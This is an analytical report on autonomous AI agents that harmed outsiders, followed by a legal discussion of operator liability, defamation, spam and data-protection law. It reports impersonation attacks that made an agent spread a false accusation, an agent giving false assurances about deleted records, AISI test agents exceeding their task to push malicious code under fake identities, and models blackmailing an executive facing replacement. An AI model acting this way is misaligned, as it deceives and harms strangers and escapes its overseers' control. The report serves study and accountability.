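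Ash could have stopped the message by comparing the sender's ID with Wendler's, as it had done in the shared channel, or by looking into the accusation, but the case study doesn't describe it doing either. A web search for the name would have led to the Book of Esther almost at once.

Ash refused some requests to send messages. Shapira asked it by email to forge a message from her own address, and it declined even after she explained that the exercise was harmless. Another researcher asked it to publish a fake system notice on Moltbook with encoded instructions for other agents. Ash decoded the text, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused. The false accusation that it did send was in plain words, described an emergency and seemed to come from its owner. Any of these differences might explain why Ash complied, but the researchers did not test them separately.

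The researchers say they did not set out to estimate failure rates. They kept trying until an attack worked, since one success is enough to prove a weakness. Several people failed to impersonate an owner before someone succeeded by opening a new channel. The paper doesn't record every failed attempt, so the case can't provide a failure rate even for this one laboratory.

The agent was also obeying an explicit order, so this case can't support the view that MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh unprompted. If anything, it makes the sceptics' explanation a little more plausible, because an agent that believes its owner is speaking may spread an accusation without being jailbroken or checking the facts.

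### Harm after ordinary instructions

Early in the study, Ash posted on Discord and Moltbook about its first week of emailing people, and named six researchers from the lab without asking them. Shapira and colleagues call this autonomous. But around the same time, Wendler had asked Ash to write a public summary of a day's events, so it is hard to say how much of its publishing was unprompted. This is still closer to the real cases than the false accusation is, because no one tricked Ash or tried to make it do harm.

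One of the six, Alex, complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove his name, which would have been a reasonable remedy. But Alex was testing how far he could push the agent with guilt, so he rejected each offer and demanded more. Ash deleted the researchers' names from its memory files, showed him what it had removed, and finally agreed to leave the server.

Ash's assurances were unreliable. It said "the record is gone" when the names were still in the conversation it was working from. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote. After more than an hour, Wendler told Ash that the server was Ash's and that it could stay, and Ash dropped its promise to leave. A stranger who complains directly to an agent may get the same kind of promise, and the operator can cancel it with one message.

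The agents also passed on opinions about people. When the agents Doug and Mira posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug noticed that Shapira had asked both of them to move files and warned Mira that this was "social engineering", meaning manipulation to get access. Doug was right, and the researchers count the exchange as safe behaviour. It also gave Shapira the idea for the false accusation, since agents could pass on a mistaken warning in the same way, and the person it named might never find out.

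David Bau, who heads the lab, told Wired that he received urgent emails from the agents complaining that "Nobody is paying attention to me" (*OpenClaw Agents Can Be Guilt-Tripped Into Self-Sabotage*). The agents had apparently learned from the web that he was in charge, and one talked about taking its concerns to the press. MJ Rathbun also looked up the person it had a grievance with before writing about him. But the article doesn't say what instructions the agents received before they emailed Bau, so the episode is weak evidence that an agent will send such emails unprompted.

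### The objection from OpenClaw's developers

OpenClaw's developers say the study used their software in a way they never intended. OpenClaw assumes one trusted operator per gateway in its security guidance, and warns that everyone who can message an agent can steer its tools. In a more recent version, it recommends a separate, isolated gateway for each customer. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not follow the recommendations, and call their setup "homebrewed".

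The fullest account of the objection is in *The Premise*, an anonymous web page that is openly hostile to the study, so its details need some caution. It attributes three complaints to Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's founder, and a colleague called Vignesh:

- The researchers put a personal assistant into a hostile group chat.
- They did not run a comparable product under the same conditions.
- They connected the agents to Moltbook, which was known to be insecure.

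The reply to the first complaint is that OpenClaw allows this. Wired wrote that "there are no technical restrictions against doing it." OpenClaw has settings that limit who can message an agent and an audit command that warns about risky settings, but the operator has to use them.

The first complaint is a good reason not to apply the results to a private agent that manages someone's calendar. It is much less convincing for an agent with a public email address or GitHub account, because strangers will write to it. MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to watch for their comments and reply. It also matters little to people who receive a false accusation whether the operator followed the manual.

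The second complaint is fair. Without a comparison, nobody can tell how much of the trouble came from OpenClaw and how much from the models, and a different agent program might have done equally badly. The third complaint has little bearing on the false accusation, which Ash received through Discord and sent out by email.

Some of the study's details also seem to have changed since its release. The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reports that two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days, but the current paper gives the length as about an hour. The change doesn't affect the false accusation, but it is a reason to prefer the current paper to early press reports.

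### The British tests on the live internet

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents try to break into them. It did not intend to involve outsiders. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran seven models a total of 122 times, and in 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

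| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent seems to have chosen the project by mistake, thinking it was connected to the task, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026). It researched the project's maintainers and wrote to them under false identities. When someone warned publicly that the proposed change contained malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and vouch for the code.

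A human maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it had opened it, but in an isolated environment meant for dangerous programs. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

This case resembles the xz-utils attack much more than MJ Rathbun's post did, because the agent combined harmful code with pressure from invented people. The evidence of deception is also clearer than in AI Village's emails about Heifer, where Tekofsky found no stated intention to deceive. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to delay the second account's comment "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

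AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access. To measure the models' full ability, it had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI says this can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed. No one had told the agents either to deceive people or to avoid doing so.

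Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets under these conditions. He is right about the hacking, since AISI had asked for it and removed the barriers to it. The false identities are more surprising. It isn't obvious that a classifier that looks for cyberattacks would stop an agent from inventing a reviewer, and AISI had assumed that the models' ordinary training would prevent such conduct without an instruction against it.

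The table suggests that Mythos 5 overstepped in about one run in five, but this is a poor estimate even for this test because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, and that it has seen no clear sign of it outside testing.

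Nearly all the public evidence comes from AISI itself. Scientific American reports that AISI declined its interview requests. AISI says it plans to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, review the incident independently.

### Whether the agents took the people for real

AISI is not sure when its agent realized it was dealing with real people. The agent was working on a simulated network and may have thought the project's maintainers were part of the exercise. The maintainers received the same code and the same lies either way. But an agent that deceives people it believes are fictional might behave better in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

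For the blackmail experiments in *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, Anthropic's researchers had sixteen models from several companies handle email at a fictional firm. The agent learned from the messages that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In the best-known version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the agent few other ways to protect itself or its goal, so this rate applies to that scenario, not to a typical office.

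Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in about 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in about 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This suggests that an agent behaves better when it suspects a test. That may not have been true of AISI's agent, because its task was to attack something and the attack would have been legitimate if the target were simulated.

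Anthropic has since reported that its Claude 4.5 models almost never resort to blackmail in this scenario. That is progress from the alarming earlier results, although the scenario had become famous by then and newer models may recognise it. The conduct of Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, in July shows that good results on the blackmail test don't establish how a model will treat outsiders during a different task.

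### Instructions and consent compared

The tests differ from the real cases in what people asked the agents to do and in whether the people affected had agreed to take part.

| Case | What a person had asked for | Who was affected | Had they agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation by Ash | Spread it to everyone, in an order from an impostor | Lab members and others on the mailing list | Participants had volunteered for the study; unclear for anyone else |
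| Names published by Ash | Email lab members and post about its work | Six researchers | Not to being named |
| AISI's July runs | Break into a simulated network | Real maintainers and other GitHub users | No |
| Anthropic's blackmail test | Handle email and pursue a company goal | An invented executive | No real person involved |
| AI Village, December 2025 | Perform acts of kindness | Pike and other recipients | No |
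| MJ Rathbun, February 2026 | Fix bugs and blog about it, with a combative SOUL.md | Shambaugh | No |

The operators of the real agents had asked for fairly harmless things, so the false accusation and the British runs are poor guides to how often an agent with a well-meaning operator will bother someone. Ash's publication of names is a better comparison. The harm there was smaller, and it came from an agent that reported on its work without considering the people in the report. AI Village's emails were similar. MJ Rathbun's post was more hostile than anything the tests produced from mild instructions, perhaps partly because of the agent's combative personality file.

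Shapira's team mostly ran its tests among willing colleagues and accused a biblical villain instead of a real person. But not everyone had agreed to take part beforehand. The agents' first task was to find lab members' addresses and send them greetings, before the open invitation to participate went out. The people who wrote to Shapira about the urgent message evidently hadn't been warned about it, though a warning would have spoiled the test.

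AISI did not ask any of the outsiders beforehand, because it had not expected the agents to contact them. Afterwards it informed GitHub, worked with the company to notify the users involved, and contacted other affected parties. Those people therefore learned who had run the agent, while Shambaugh still does not know who ran the one in his case. But the people AISI reached had already spent time on a government test they knew nothing about, and one had opened the malicious code. AISI now says that internet access must be justified for each evaluation, and that it is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

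Blocking internet access during a test protects strangers but makes the test easier for a model to detect. Researchers could instead recruit maintainers who agree that an agent may approach them without notice over several months. These volunteers would probably be more suspicious than most people, so the results might understate how easily an agent can fool people, but all the subjects would have agreed to take part.

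## What the law says an operator owes to a stranger

Shambaugh and Pike had no contract with the people whose agents wrote about them or to them, so they would have to rely on a statute or on tort law, which lets people sue over certain wrongs without a contract. Defamation law covers attacks on a reputation, and anti-spam and data-protection rules cover unwanted email. The law offers little remedy for lost time, the most common harm these agents cause.

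A stranger who has no contract with the operator has one small advantage, which is that their lawsuit is more likely to stay in court. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after Bing's AI summary confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. *Defamation in the AI Era*, a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the court sent the dispute to arbitration in October 2024. Arbitration normally requires an agreement between the parties, so an operator could not easily force it on someone who had never accepted any terms.

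### Fact and opinion in the attack post

Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* lists what a plaintiff must prove in an American defamation case. The defendant must have made a false factual claim that was damaging to the plaintiff's reputation, and someone else must have received it. The defendant must also have been at fault, and the claim must have caused harm. Shambaugh called the attack post "defamatory". It was in the everyday sense, but in court he would have trouble proving even the first element, a false and damaging factual claim.

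American law has no blanket exemption for opinions. Under *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a Supreme Court decision, a plaintiff can sue over an opinion if it states or implies a fact that can be proved false. The parts of the post fare differently under that test:

| What the agent wrote | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| Matplotlib accepted a 25% speed-up from Shambaugh and refused a 36% one | Fact, but the figures came from real benchmarks |
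| He acted out of "prejudice" | Opinion about a reason that he had given openly |
| He felt threatened and was protecting "his little fiefdom" | Disputed, because it is a claim about his motives |
| The hallucinated details that Shambaugh mentions | Fact, and false, but he hasn't listed them |

A court can treat a claim about someone's motive as a fact that evidence could disprove. The Delaware Superior Court did so in *Armenta v. G/O Media* (2024), when it refused to dismiss a suit against the sports site Deadspin, which had accused a child of wearing face paint and a headdress out of hatred for Black people and Native Americans. Shambaugh could argue that the agent's statement "It's insecurity, plain and simple" is the same kind of claim. But insecurity is vaguer than racial hatred, and an accusation of it does far less damage to a reputation. Courts also tend to protect a guess about someone's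 motives when readers know the facts behind it, and the agent was guessing from a short public comment.

Shambaugh could also sue over what the post implied. Quinn Emanuel points out that a statement can be defamatory in context even if it isn't literally false. The agent compared the two speed-ups in a way that implied a double standard, and it left out that Shambaugh had found the second one himself and saved it for a beginner. This is probably his best argument from the quoted text, but his case would still be modest unless the hallucinated details turned out to be serious.

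### Publishing a text that nobody read

In defamation law, "publication" means intentionally or carelessly communicating a statement to someone other than its target. Many people read the attack post, so the dispute would be about who communicated it. The operator says no person read it before it went online.

The agent can't be the defendant, because a program has no legal personality and no money. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, the operator published the post, using the agent as a tool. The operator had told the agent to blog frequently, and so intended it to publish posts without knowing what each would contain. That weakens the defense that the operator didn't choose the words or even know about them.

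*When AI Speaks for Itself*, by the Canadian law firm Bennett Jones, similarly concludes that the more discretion an agent has to gather information and publish conclusions, the harder its controller will find it to claim a passive role. It also mentions a Canadian decision in which Air Canada tried to avoid liability by treating its AI tool as a separate entity, and failed. But the claimant was a customer, so the decision doesn't settle what a company owes to a stranger.

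The operator may also have published the post, in the legal sense, by leaving it up during the six days the agent kept running after the attack. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a person can be liable if they know that defamatory material is on display on property they control and unreasonably fail to remove it. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California appeal court applied this principle to a tavern whose staff had failed to remove an insulting message about a woman from the lavatory wall after a complaint. MJ Rathbun's operator controlled the blog and had heard that people were reacting badly to the agent's comment. Shambaugh would still need to prove that the operator knew what the post linked in that comment contained, which became harder to deny once the press had covered it.

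### Is "you respond, dont ask me" negligent?

How much fault Shambaugh must prove depends on whether a court considers him a public figure. A private person can generally win by showing negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Shambaugh would probably count as a private person. He maintained a widely used library but was not a celebrity. The publicity came from the attack, and under *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) a defendant can't turn someone into a public figure by defaming them.

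Some American judges test for negligence by comparing the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm without it, P, multiplied by the size of that harm, L. Skipping the precaution is negligent if B < PL. Judge Learned Hand set out this formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Suppose that reading an 1,100-word post takes five minutes and that an attack takes up five hours of its target's time. Reading every draft then saves more time than it takes if more than one post in 60 would be an attack. Nobody knows the rate, and it may well be lower. But an operator could spend less time by reading only posts that name a person, and damage to a reputation makes L larger than five hours.

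The operator's best defence is that nobody could have foreseen the attack, because no agent was known to have done anything like it. But courts in tort cases usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and by February 2026 it was common knowledge that language models make false statements. The operator had also told the agent to blog about its dealings with other programmers, to answer them without asking first, and not to let anyone "bully or intimidate" it. Telling the agent to answer without asking is probably not negligent by itself, because an operator can sensibly let an agent answer a question about a failed test. Combined with the other instructions and no review of the posts, it could support a finding of negligence. An operator who used the same setup today would have a weaker defence, because the attack on Shambaugh is now well known.

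Actual malice would be much harder to prove, because an operator who never read the post didn't know that anything in it was false. This gives operators an awkward incentive not to read what their agents post. The Supreme Court limited that incentive slightly in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), when it held that deliberately avoiding the truth can amount to actual malice, though merely failing to investigate does not. A lawyer could present "you respond, dont ask me" as deliberate avoidance, though it reads more like impatience.

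Shambaugh would then have to show harm. Some readers took the agent's side, which is evidence that the post damaged his reputation with them, but he hasn't reported losing a job or money. A court can presume damage for some kinds of defamation, such as accusations about someone's professional conduct. The Supreme Court has restricted this when the subject is of public concern and the plaintiff hasn't proved actual malice. He might therefore prove every other element and recover very little.

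He couldn't easily avoid these difficulties by suing for ordinary negligence instead. An analysis for the California Legislature explains that state law makes people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of "ordinary care or skill". But when there is no physical injury, courts are cautious about awarding damages for hurt feelings or financial loss, and they don't usually let a plaintiff avoid the limits on defamation suits by giving the claim another name.

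### The suits against AI companies

Courts have considered false statements by AI systems mainly in suits against the companies that run them:

| Case | What the AI system allegedly stated | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia | A radio host had embezzled money | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Meta*, Delaware | False claims about the activist Robby Starbuck | Filed April 2025, dropped that August |
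| *Wolf River Electric v. Google*, Minnesota | The state attorney general had sued a solar company | Returned to state court, January 2026 |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware | Invented sexual assault allegations and a criminal record | Google's motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google*, federal court in Illinois | An author had murdered three women | Amended complaint filed, October 2026 |

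Mark Walters lost on nearly every element. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* explains that the court thought no reasonable reader would take ChatGPT's answer as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors. The court also found no negligence, after an expert testified that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such mistakes. And Walters couldn't show harm. According to The Daily Record (2025), the only person who saw the claim was a journalist testing ChatGPT, and he recognised at once that it was false.

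Wolf River Electric has much better evidence of harm. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told Wolf River they had cancelled contracts after Google searches led them to believe the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales practices. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but in January 2026 a judge ruled that it had applied too late, without deciding who should win the case.

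Judge Adams's ruling in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) is the fullest for a plaintiff. Starbuck lists 22 false statements, the first dated 14 August 2025. He says he warned Google's legal department in writing on 31 July and 12 August, and that the falsehoods continued. Google relied on *Walters*, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia court decided that case after the parties had gathered evidence. She had no evidence yet, so she couldn't tell what warnings Google had shown to whom. She also noted that under Delaware law a plaintiff doesn't have to prove that readers believed the statement.

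At that stage, Delaware courts ask only whether a claim is possible, and this ruling shows how low that standard is. Part of Starbuck's evidence is that Google's AI "admitted" giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a deliberate bias against people like him. Google objected that he was calling its AI a habitual liar and then asking the court to believe it. The objection is strong, because a model can invent a figure about its users as easily as it can invent a criminal record. Adams let the allegations stand for now, but she may well see them differently once the parties have exchanged evidence. Google had also accepted, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so she didn't decide that question.

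James Keene, whose time in prison inspired the television series *Black Bird*, has had a more mixed result in his defamation suit against Google. In September 2026, according to World Journal's Chinese-language news report *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, a judge accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissal, rejected two others and let Keene file a new complaint. He filed it on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) says he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, were still making false claims about him in late September, long after he had told the company they were wrong.

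German courts have moved faster. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) recounts that a Munich court ordered Google to stop linking two publishers to scams. The court treated the AI summary as Google's own statement and rejected the argument that users could check the sources. A court in Aachen followed this reasoning on 24 September and ordered Google to stop repeating a criminal allegation about a doctor, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation. But Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that a Berlin court treated the summaries as a form of search result in a trademark case, and that Google settled the Munich case before a higher court could rule. A quick order to take down a post may help someone in Shambaugh's position more than damages years later, but American courts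 rarely grant such orders before a final judgment because of the First Amendment.

### An agent's post compared with a chatbot's answer

Some of the defences that helped OpenAI would not help an operator much. ChatGPT gave its false answer to one user, who had seen warnings about errors, while an agent's blog post can reach anyone, including people who follow a link and know nothing about the author. MJ Rathbun's website identified the author as an agent, which might make a careful reader sceptical, but that is a much weaker warning than a notice that the text may be false.

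Companies can also suggest that the plaintiff provoked the output. Bloomberg Law quotes one response to Starbuck's claims, which said that anyone "creative enough" can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. Shambaugh didn't prompt the agent; he only closed a pull request. The evidence of negligence would differ too. OpenAI could describe its work to reduce errors across the industry, while MJ Rathbun's operator would have to defend a few short messages and a personality file.

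In other respects, an operator is in a better legal position than Google. Starbuck and Keene say they warned Google repeatedly before it made at least some of the statements they are suing over. Shambaugh could not have warned an operator he couldn't identify, and the agent published its attack before he knew there was anything to complain about. His argument about notice therefore covers only the days the post stayed online.

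By contrast, TomWikiAssist's operator, Jacobs, is easy to identify, and he has said that he may have suggested the agent write about its experience. An editor who sued him would have less trouble proving publication, but would have little to sue over because the agent's posts are mostly complaints and opinions.

### Whether a thank-you note is spam

American anti-spam law would do little to help Pike. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 mainly covers commercial email, which it defines as messages whose "primary purpose" is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service. Claude Opus 4.5's email thanked Pike for his work and didn't offer him a product or service. Its signature included the project's web address, but a nonprofit's link at the bottom of a thank-you note is unlikely to make the note an advertisement.

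The autumn emails are harder to classify. The agents were promoting a benefits checker and a puzzle game, which looks like advertising, but both were free and Sage is a nonprofit. The Act doesn't exempt nonprofits, so the classification depends on whether a court would call the tool or the game a commercial product. The Act prohibits misleading sender details and deceptive subject lines, but false claims in the body, such as the invented endorsements, fall mostly under general consumer-protection law.

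The sales emails from Elif, Razzlo and Organ's agent are much more clearly commercial. Each would need a way to opt out, a postal address and a clear indication that it was an advertisement. The Act doesn't require the recipient's consent, so an operator can lawfully have an agent send one unwanted sales pitch to each of a million strangers if the emails meet those conditions and the agent stops emailing anyone who opts out. Kai Gritun's email to Lawson falls in between, because it offered help with his projects but didn't mention the paid services that Socket found the agent advertising elsewhere.

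The Act also has stiffer penalties for senders who automatically collect addresses from websites that have promised not to share them, or who generate addresses by combining names and letters. These penalties apply only to commercial emails that already break one of the Act's main rules, so they would not apply to the note to Pike, even though Opus 4.5's use of GitHub commits and the addresses that the agents invented in the autumn sound similar to these practices.

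An ordinary recipient can't sue under the Act, even when a sender breaks it. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and some other authorities can, as can internet providers harmed by the messages. Older tort law is little help to recipients either. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent critical emails to thousands of Intel staff. The California Supreme Court held that this was not trespass to Intel's computers, because the messages hadn't damaged or impaired them. The court did not count the time that employees spent reading the emails, so a single thank-you note would not be trespass under the same test.

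### Harvested addresses in Europe

European law protects recipients more. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before anyone sends marketing email to an individual, and Britain's Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations have a similar rule. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, counts a nonprofit's promotion of its aims as marketing. Britain protects companies' addresses less than those of private individuals, which would matter for the emails to charities. A note that only thanks someone probably isn't marketing under either law.

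The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), of which Britain has kept its own version, applies whether or not a message is commercial. An email address that identifies a person is personal data, even if that person has left it in a public code history. Whoever decides why and how to use the data, normally the operator, needs a legal basis for using it. Without consent, the only plausible basis for these emails is "legitimate interests". To rely on it, the operator must have a legitimate purpose that requires the data and show that the recipient's interests don't outweigh that purpose.

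Thanking a programmer is a legitimate purpose, but an operator would have trouble showing that it needed a hidden address when the agent could have thanked the person publicly. One polite email is a small intrusion, but someone who has hidden their address on their profile hasn't invited strangers to extract it from a commit, and doing this to dozens of people weakens the operator's case. The operator must also tell the recipient, no later than the first message, who is using their data, why, and where it came from. A notice that the sender is an AI meets only part of that requirement.

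The GDPR may not apply to Sage. It covers organisations outside the EU when they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour, and a thank-you note from an American project doesn't obviously do either. It would apply more readily to an operator based in the EU. Hobbyists there could try to claim the exemption for purely personal activities, but in *Lindqvist* (2003) the EU's highest court refused it to a Swedish church volunteer who had put details about her colleagues on a public website. If MJ Rathbun's operator lives in the EU, Shambaugh might therefore also have rights under the GDPR against the attack post, subject to national protections for free expression.

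A person with such rights can object to the use of their data, ask for its deletion, complain to a regulator for free, and claim compensation for distress they can prove. For a recipient who mainly wants the emails to stop, these remedies are better than anything in the CAN-SPAM Act.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

In all these cases, an operator's obvious excuse is that the agent acted by itself. A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, restricts that excuse. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The wording could cover the operator, the makers of the agent software and the model provider.

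The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and the rest of the section supports that reading by letting defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly or wholly at fault. In a California suit, MJ Rathbun's operator couldn't argue that they weren't responsible because the agent wrote the attack, but they could argue that they had no reason to expect it to attack anyone. Much of the same evidence would support both arguments.

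AB 316 doesn't create a new right to sue. Shambaugh would still have to prove a false statement of fact, publication and fault, and a Californian who received a thank-you note from an agent would still have no claim for the time spent reading it. In these cases, the law would mainly stop a court from treating the agent as a separate wrongdoer and shifting the blame to it. The law would apply only if California law governed the dispute, which is hard to predict when nobody knows where the operator lives.

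### Who should pay

Shambaugh has called for rules on "operator liability and ownership traceability" that platforms would have a duty to enforce. The case for holding operators liable is that they choose the agent's goals and accounts, get whatever benefit it brings, and can switch it off. *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) argues that because AI programs don't have intentions as people do, rules that depend on intention could leave nobody responsible for harm. It proposes objective standards of conduct, and argues that someone who replaces a human agent with an AI one should not owe less care as a result. By that reasoning, failing to check the blog's posts is as poor an excuse for an operator who uses an AI agent as it would be for one who hired a person to write them.

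Operator liability may fail in practice because the operator cannot be found or cannot pay. Metodo Viral's *When artificial intelligence decides to attack on its own*, which seems to rework an MIT Technology Review article, reports the law professor Noam Kolt's view that new liability standards would be unenforceable without a reliable way to trace agents to their owners. This is a serious objection to relying on operator liability alone, but a weaker reason to reject it altogether, because some operators, such as Sage and Jacobs, are known.

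A court or legislature would also have to choose between negligence and strict liability, under which the operator pays even after taking reasonable care. Under strict liability, a stranger wouldn't have to prove what happened on a machine they can't inspect. Even careful operators would also have a reason to run fewer agents. Ryan Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, argues against applying strict liability to machines that are safer than a reasonable person, because it would discourage people from using them. His argument is less persuasive for agents that write to strangers than for self-driving cars. Researchers can compare the cars' accident rates with human drivers', but nobody has shown that the agents behave better than people.

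Strict liability for defamation would also conflict with *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), in which the Supreme Court required some fault, at least when the subject is of public concern. Legislators therefore have more freedom to impose strict liability for unwanted emails than for attack posts.

The philosopher Seth Lazar compares an agent to a dog that its owner should let off the lead only if it reliably obeys. He was describing a social norm, but the law on dogs offers a useful middle course. Traditionally, owners are strictly liable for harm done by an animal they know is dangerous, and otherwise liable only if they were careless. Under this rule, an operator whose agent had already attacked someone would be liable for another attack, however careful they had been. MJ Rathbun's operator would still face a negligence claim for the first attack.

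OpenClaw's developers never saw the attack post, but they set the defaults that thousands of operators leave unchanged. A stricter default rule on publishing could prevent more harm than suing operators one at a time. The argument against making the developers pay is that they give the software away and can't control what people add to it, and MJ Rathbun's operator had added a good deal. Product-liability law also fits badly, because it mostly covers physical injury and damaged property. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, includes software, but it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity and doesn't cover harm to a reputation.

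The model provider has the most money, and its model produced the words. The Volokh Conspiracy's discussion of the Munich ruling argues that an American AI company could be liable for accusations its own program creates, because the federal immunity for other people's content would not cover them. But a provider sees requests from a customer's agent and may not know which text will become a public post. It also can't check whether a claim about an unknown programmer is true. The provider's best argument is that liability for every falsehood would push it to block truthful criticism as well.

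As a compromise, *Defamation by AI* (2026) proposes heightened liability for developers once they have notice of a specific falsehood, a negligence standard for deployers that depends on the context, and an actual malice standard for end-users. The scheme is reasonable for chatbots, but an OpenClaw operator is both deployer and end-user, and those roles carry very different standards. The deployer's standard fits better because the operator decides what the agent may publish without review. The notice rule would also do little for a stranger who can't tell which company's model wrote the post, as could happen with MJ Rathbun, whose operator used models from several companies.

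On balance, the operator should answer first, under a negligence standard that treats unreviewed posts about named people as risky. A provider or platform that has received a specific complaint and can act on it has a weaker but still reasonable duty. A real drawback is that some victims of anonymous operators would go without compensation because the larger companies would not have to pay for everything.

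### MJ Rathbun's argument for its operator

In a GitHub comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the agent rejected the idea that "the operator is responsible". It wrote that a human subordinate "can be corrected, retrained, or terminated", but an operator can do little to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note".

This is wrong about OpenClaw. The operator could have required approval for each post, taken away the agent's GitHub account or stopped the program, and the account did later stop posting. An operator has far more control over an agent than an employer has over an employee, who can refuse an order or resign.

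A better version of the argument draws on *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025), which suggests that the usual ways of managing an agent, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, may not work well on AI systems that act very fast and make decisions that are hard to interpret. The risk of losing a job gives a person a reason to hold back before publishing an insult, and MJ Rathbun had no job to lose. But if punishment afterwards is less effective, the operator has more reason to set limits beforehand, so the argument supports operator liability.

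Employment law doesn't support the agent's conclusion either. An employer is generally liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer had forbidden those wrongs and could do nothing more to prevent them. If a court applied that rule by analogy, it would ask whether writing the post was part of the agent's job. The court would probably find that it was, because the operator had told the agent to respond to comments and blog about its work.

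The agent also got the effect of timing backwards. It wrote that a boss who says "don't do that again" after the event "bears less responsibility than one who preaches restraint beforehand". Advice to avoid quarrels would have helped the operator's case most if it had come before the attack, but according to the agent, it came afterwards.

### Lawsuits and complaints over the agents

In the post that reproduced the agent's comment, Shambaugh called for new policy but did not announce a lawsuit. It is not clear from the public accounts of these cases whether he or anyone else has since sued an operator or complained to a regulator. Regulators often handle data-protection complaints privately, so the lack of a reported complaint is weak evidence that nobody made one. American states typically allow one to three years to sue for defamation, so a suit over a post from February 2026 could come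 as late as 2029 in some states.

A suit would also cost far more than most of these people have lost. Pike would recover almost nothing even if he won, and it is uncertain whether Shambaugh could prove falsity or harm. Among the organisations, Heifer International might have the clearest grievance, because the agents falsely advertised its support and American trademark law allows some claims for false endorsement. But the tool was free and only a few dozen of the emails arrived, so a lawyer would struggle to quantify the damage.

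## Finding an anonymous operator

MJ Rathbun's operator eventually wrote to Shambaugh but never gave a name. To sue the operator, Shambaugh would have to get the name from the companies whose services the agent used, and they would probably want a court order first.

### Traces, and a request to the platform

An agent's public commits record a time zone and an email address, which anyone can find the way Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's. But the address is only what the operator or the agent entered, and many virtual machines run on UTC wherever their owner lives. A reader of Shambaugh's blog wondered whether one person was running a group of agents named after crustacean specialists, which would at least have given people other accounts to look for. Such clues can link accounts to each other, but they rarely lead to a legal name, and amateurs who follow them may accuse the wrong person.

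The target can also complain to the platform, which may remove the post under its own rules or forward a message to the account holder. Platforms don't usually identify a user to a private person without legal process, but it is still worth asking the platform early, in writing, to preserve its sign-in records. Companies often delete these records after some months, even if the account's public pages stay online.

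### Suing an unnamed defendant

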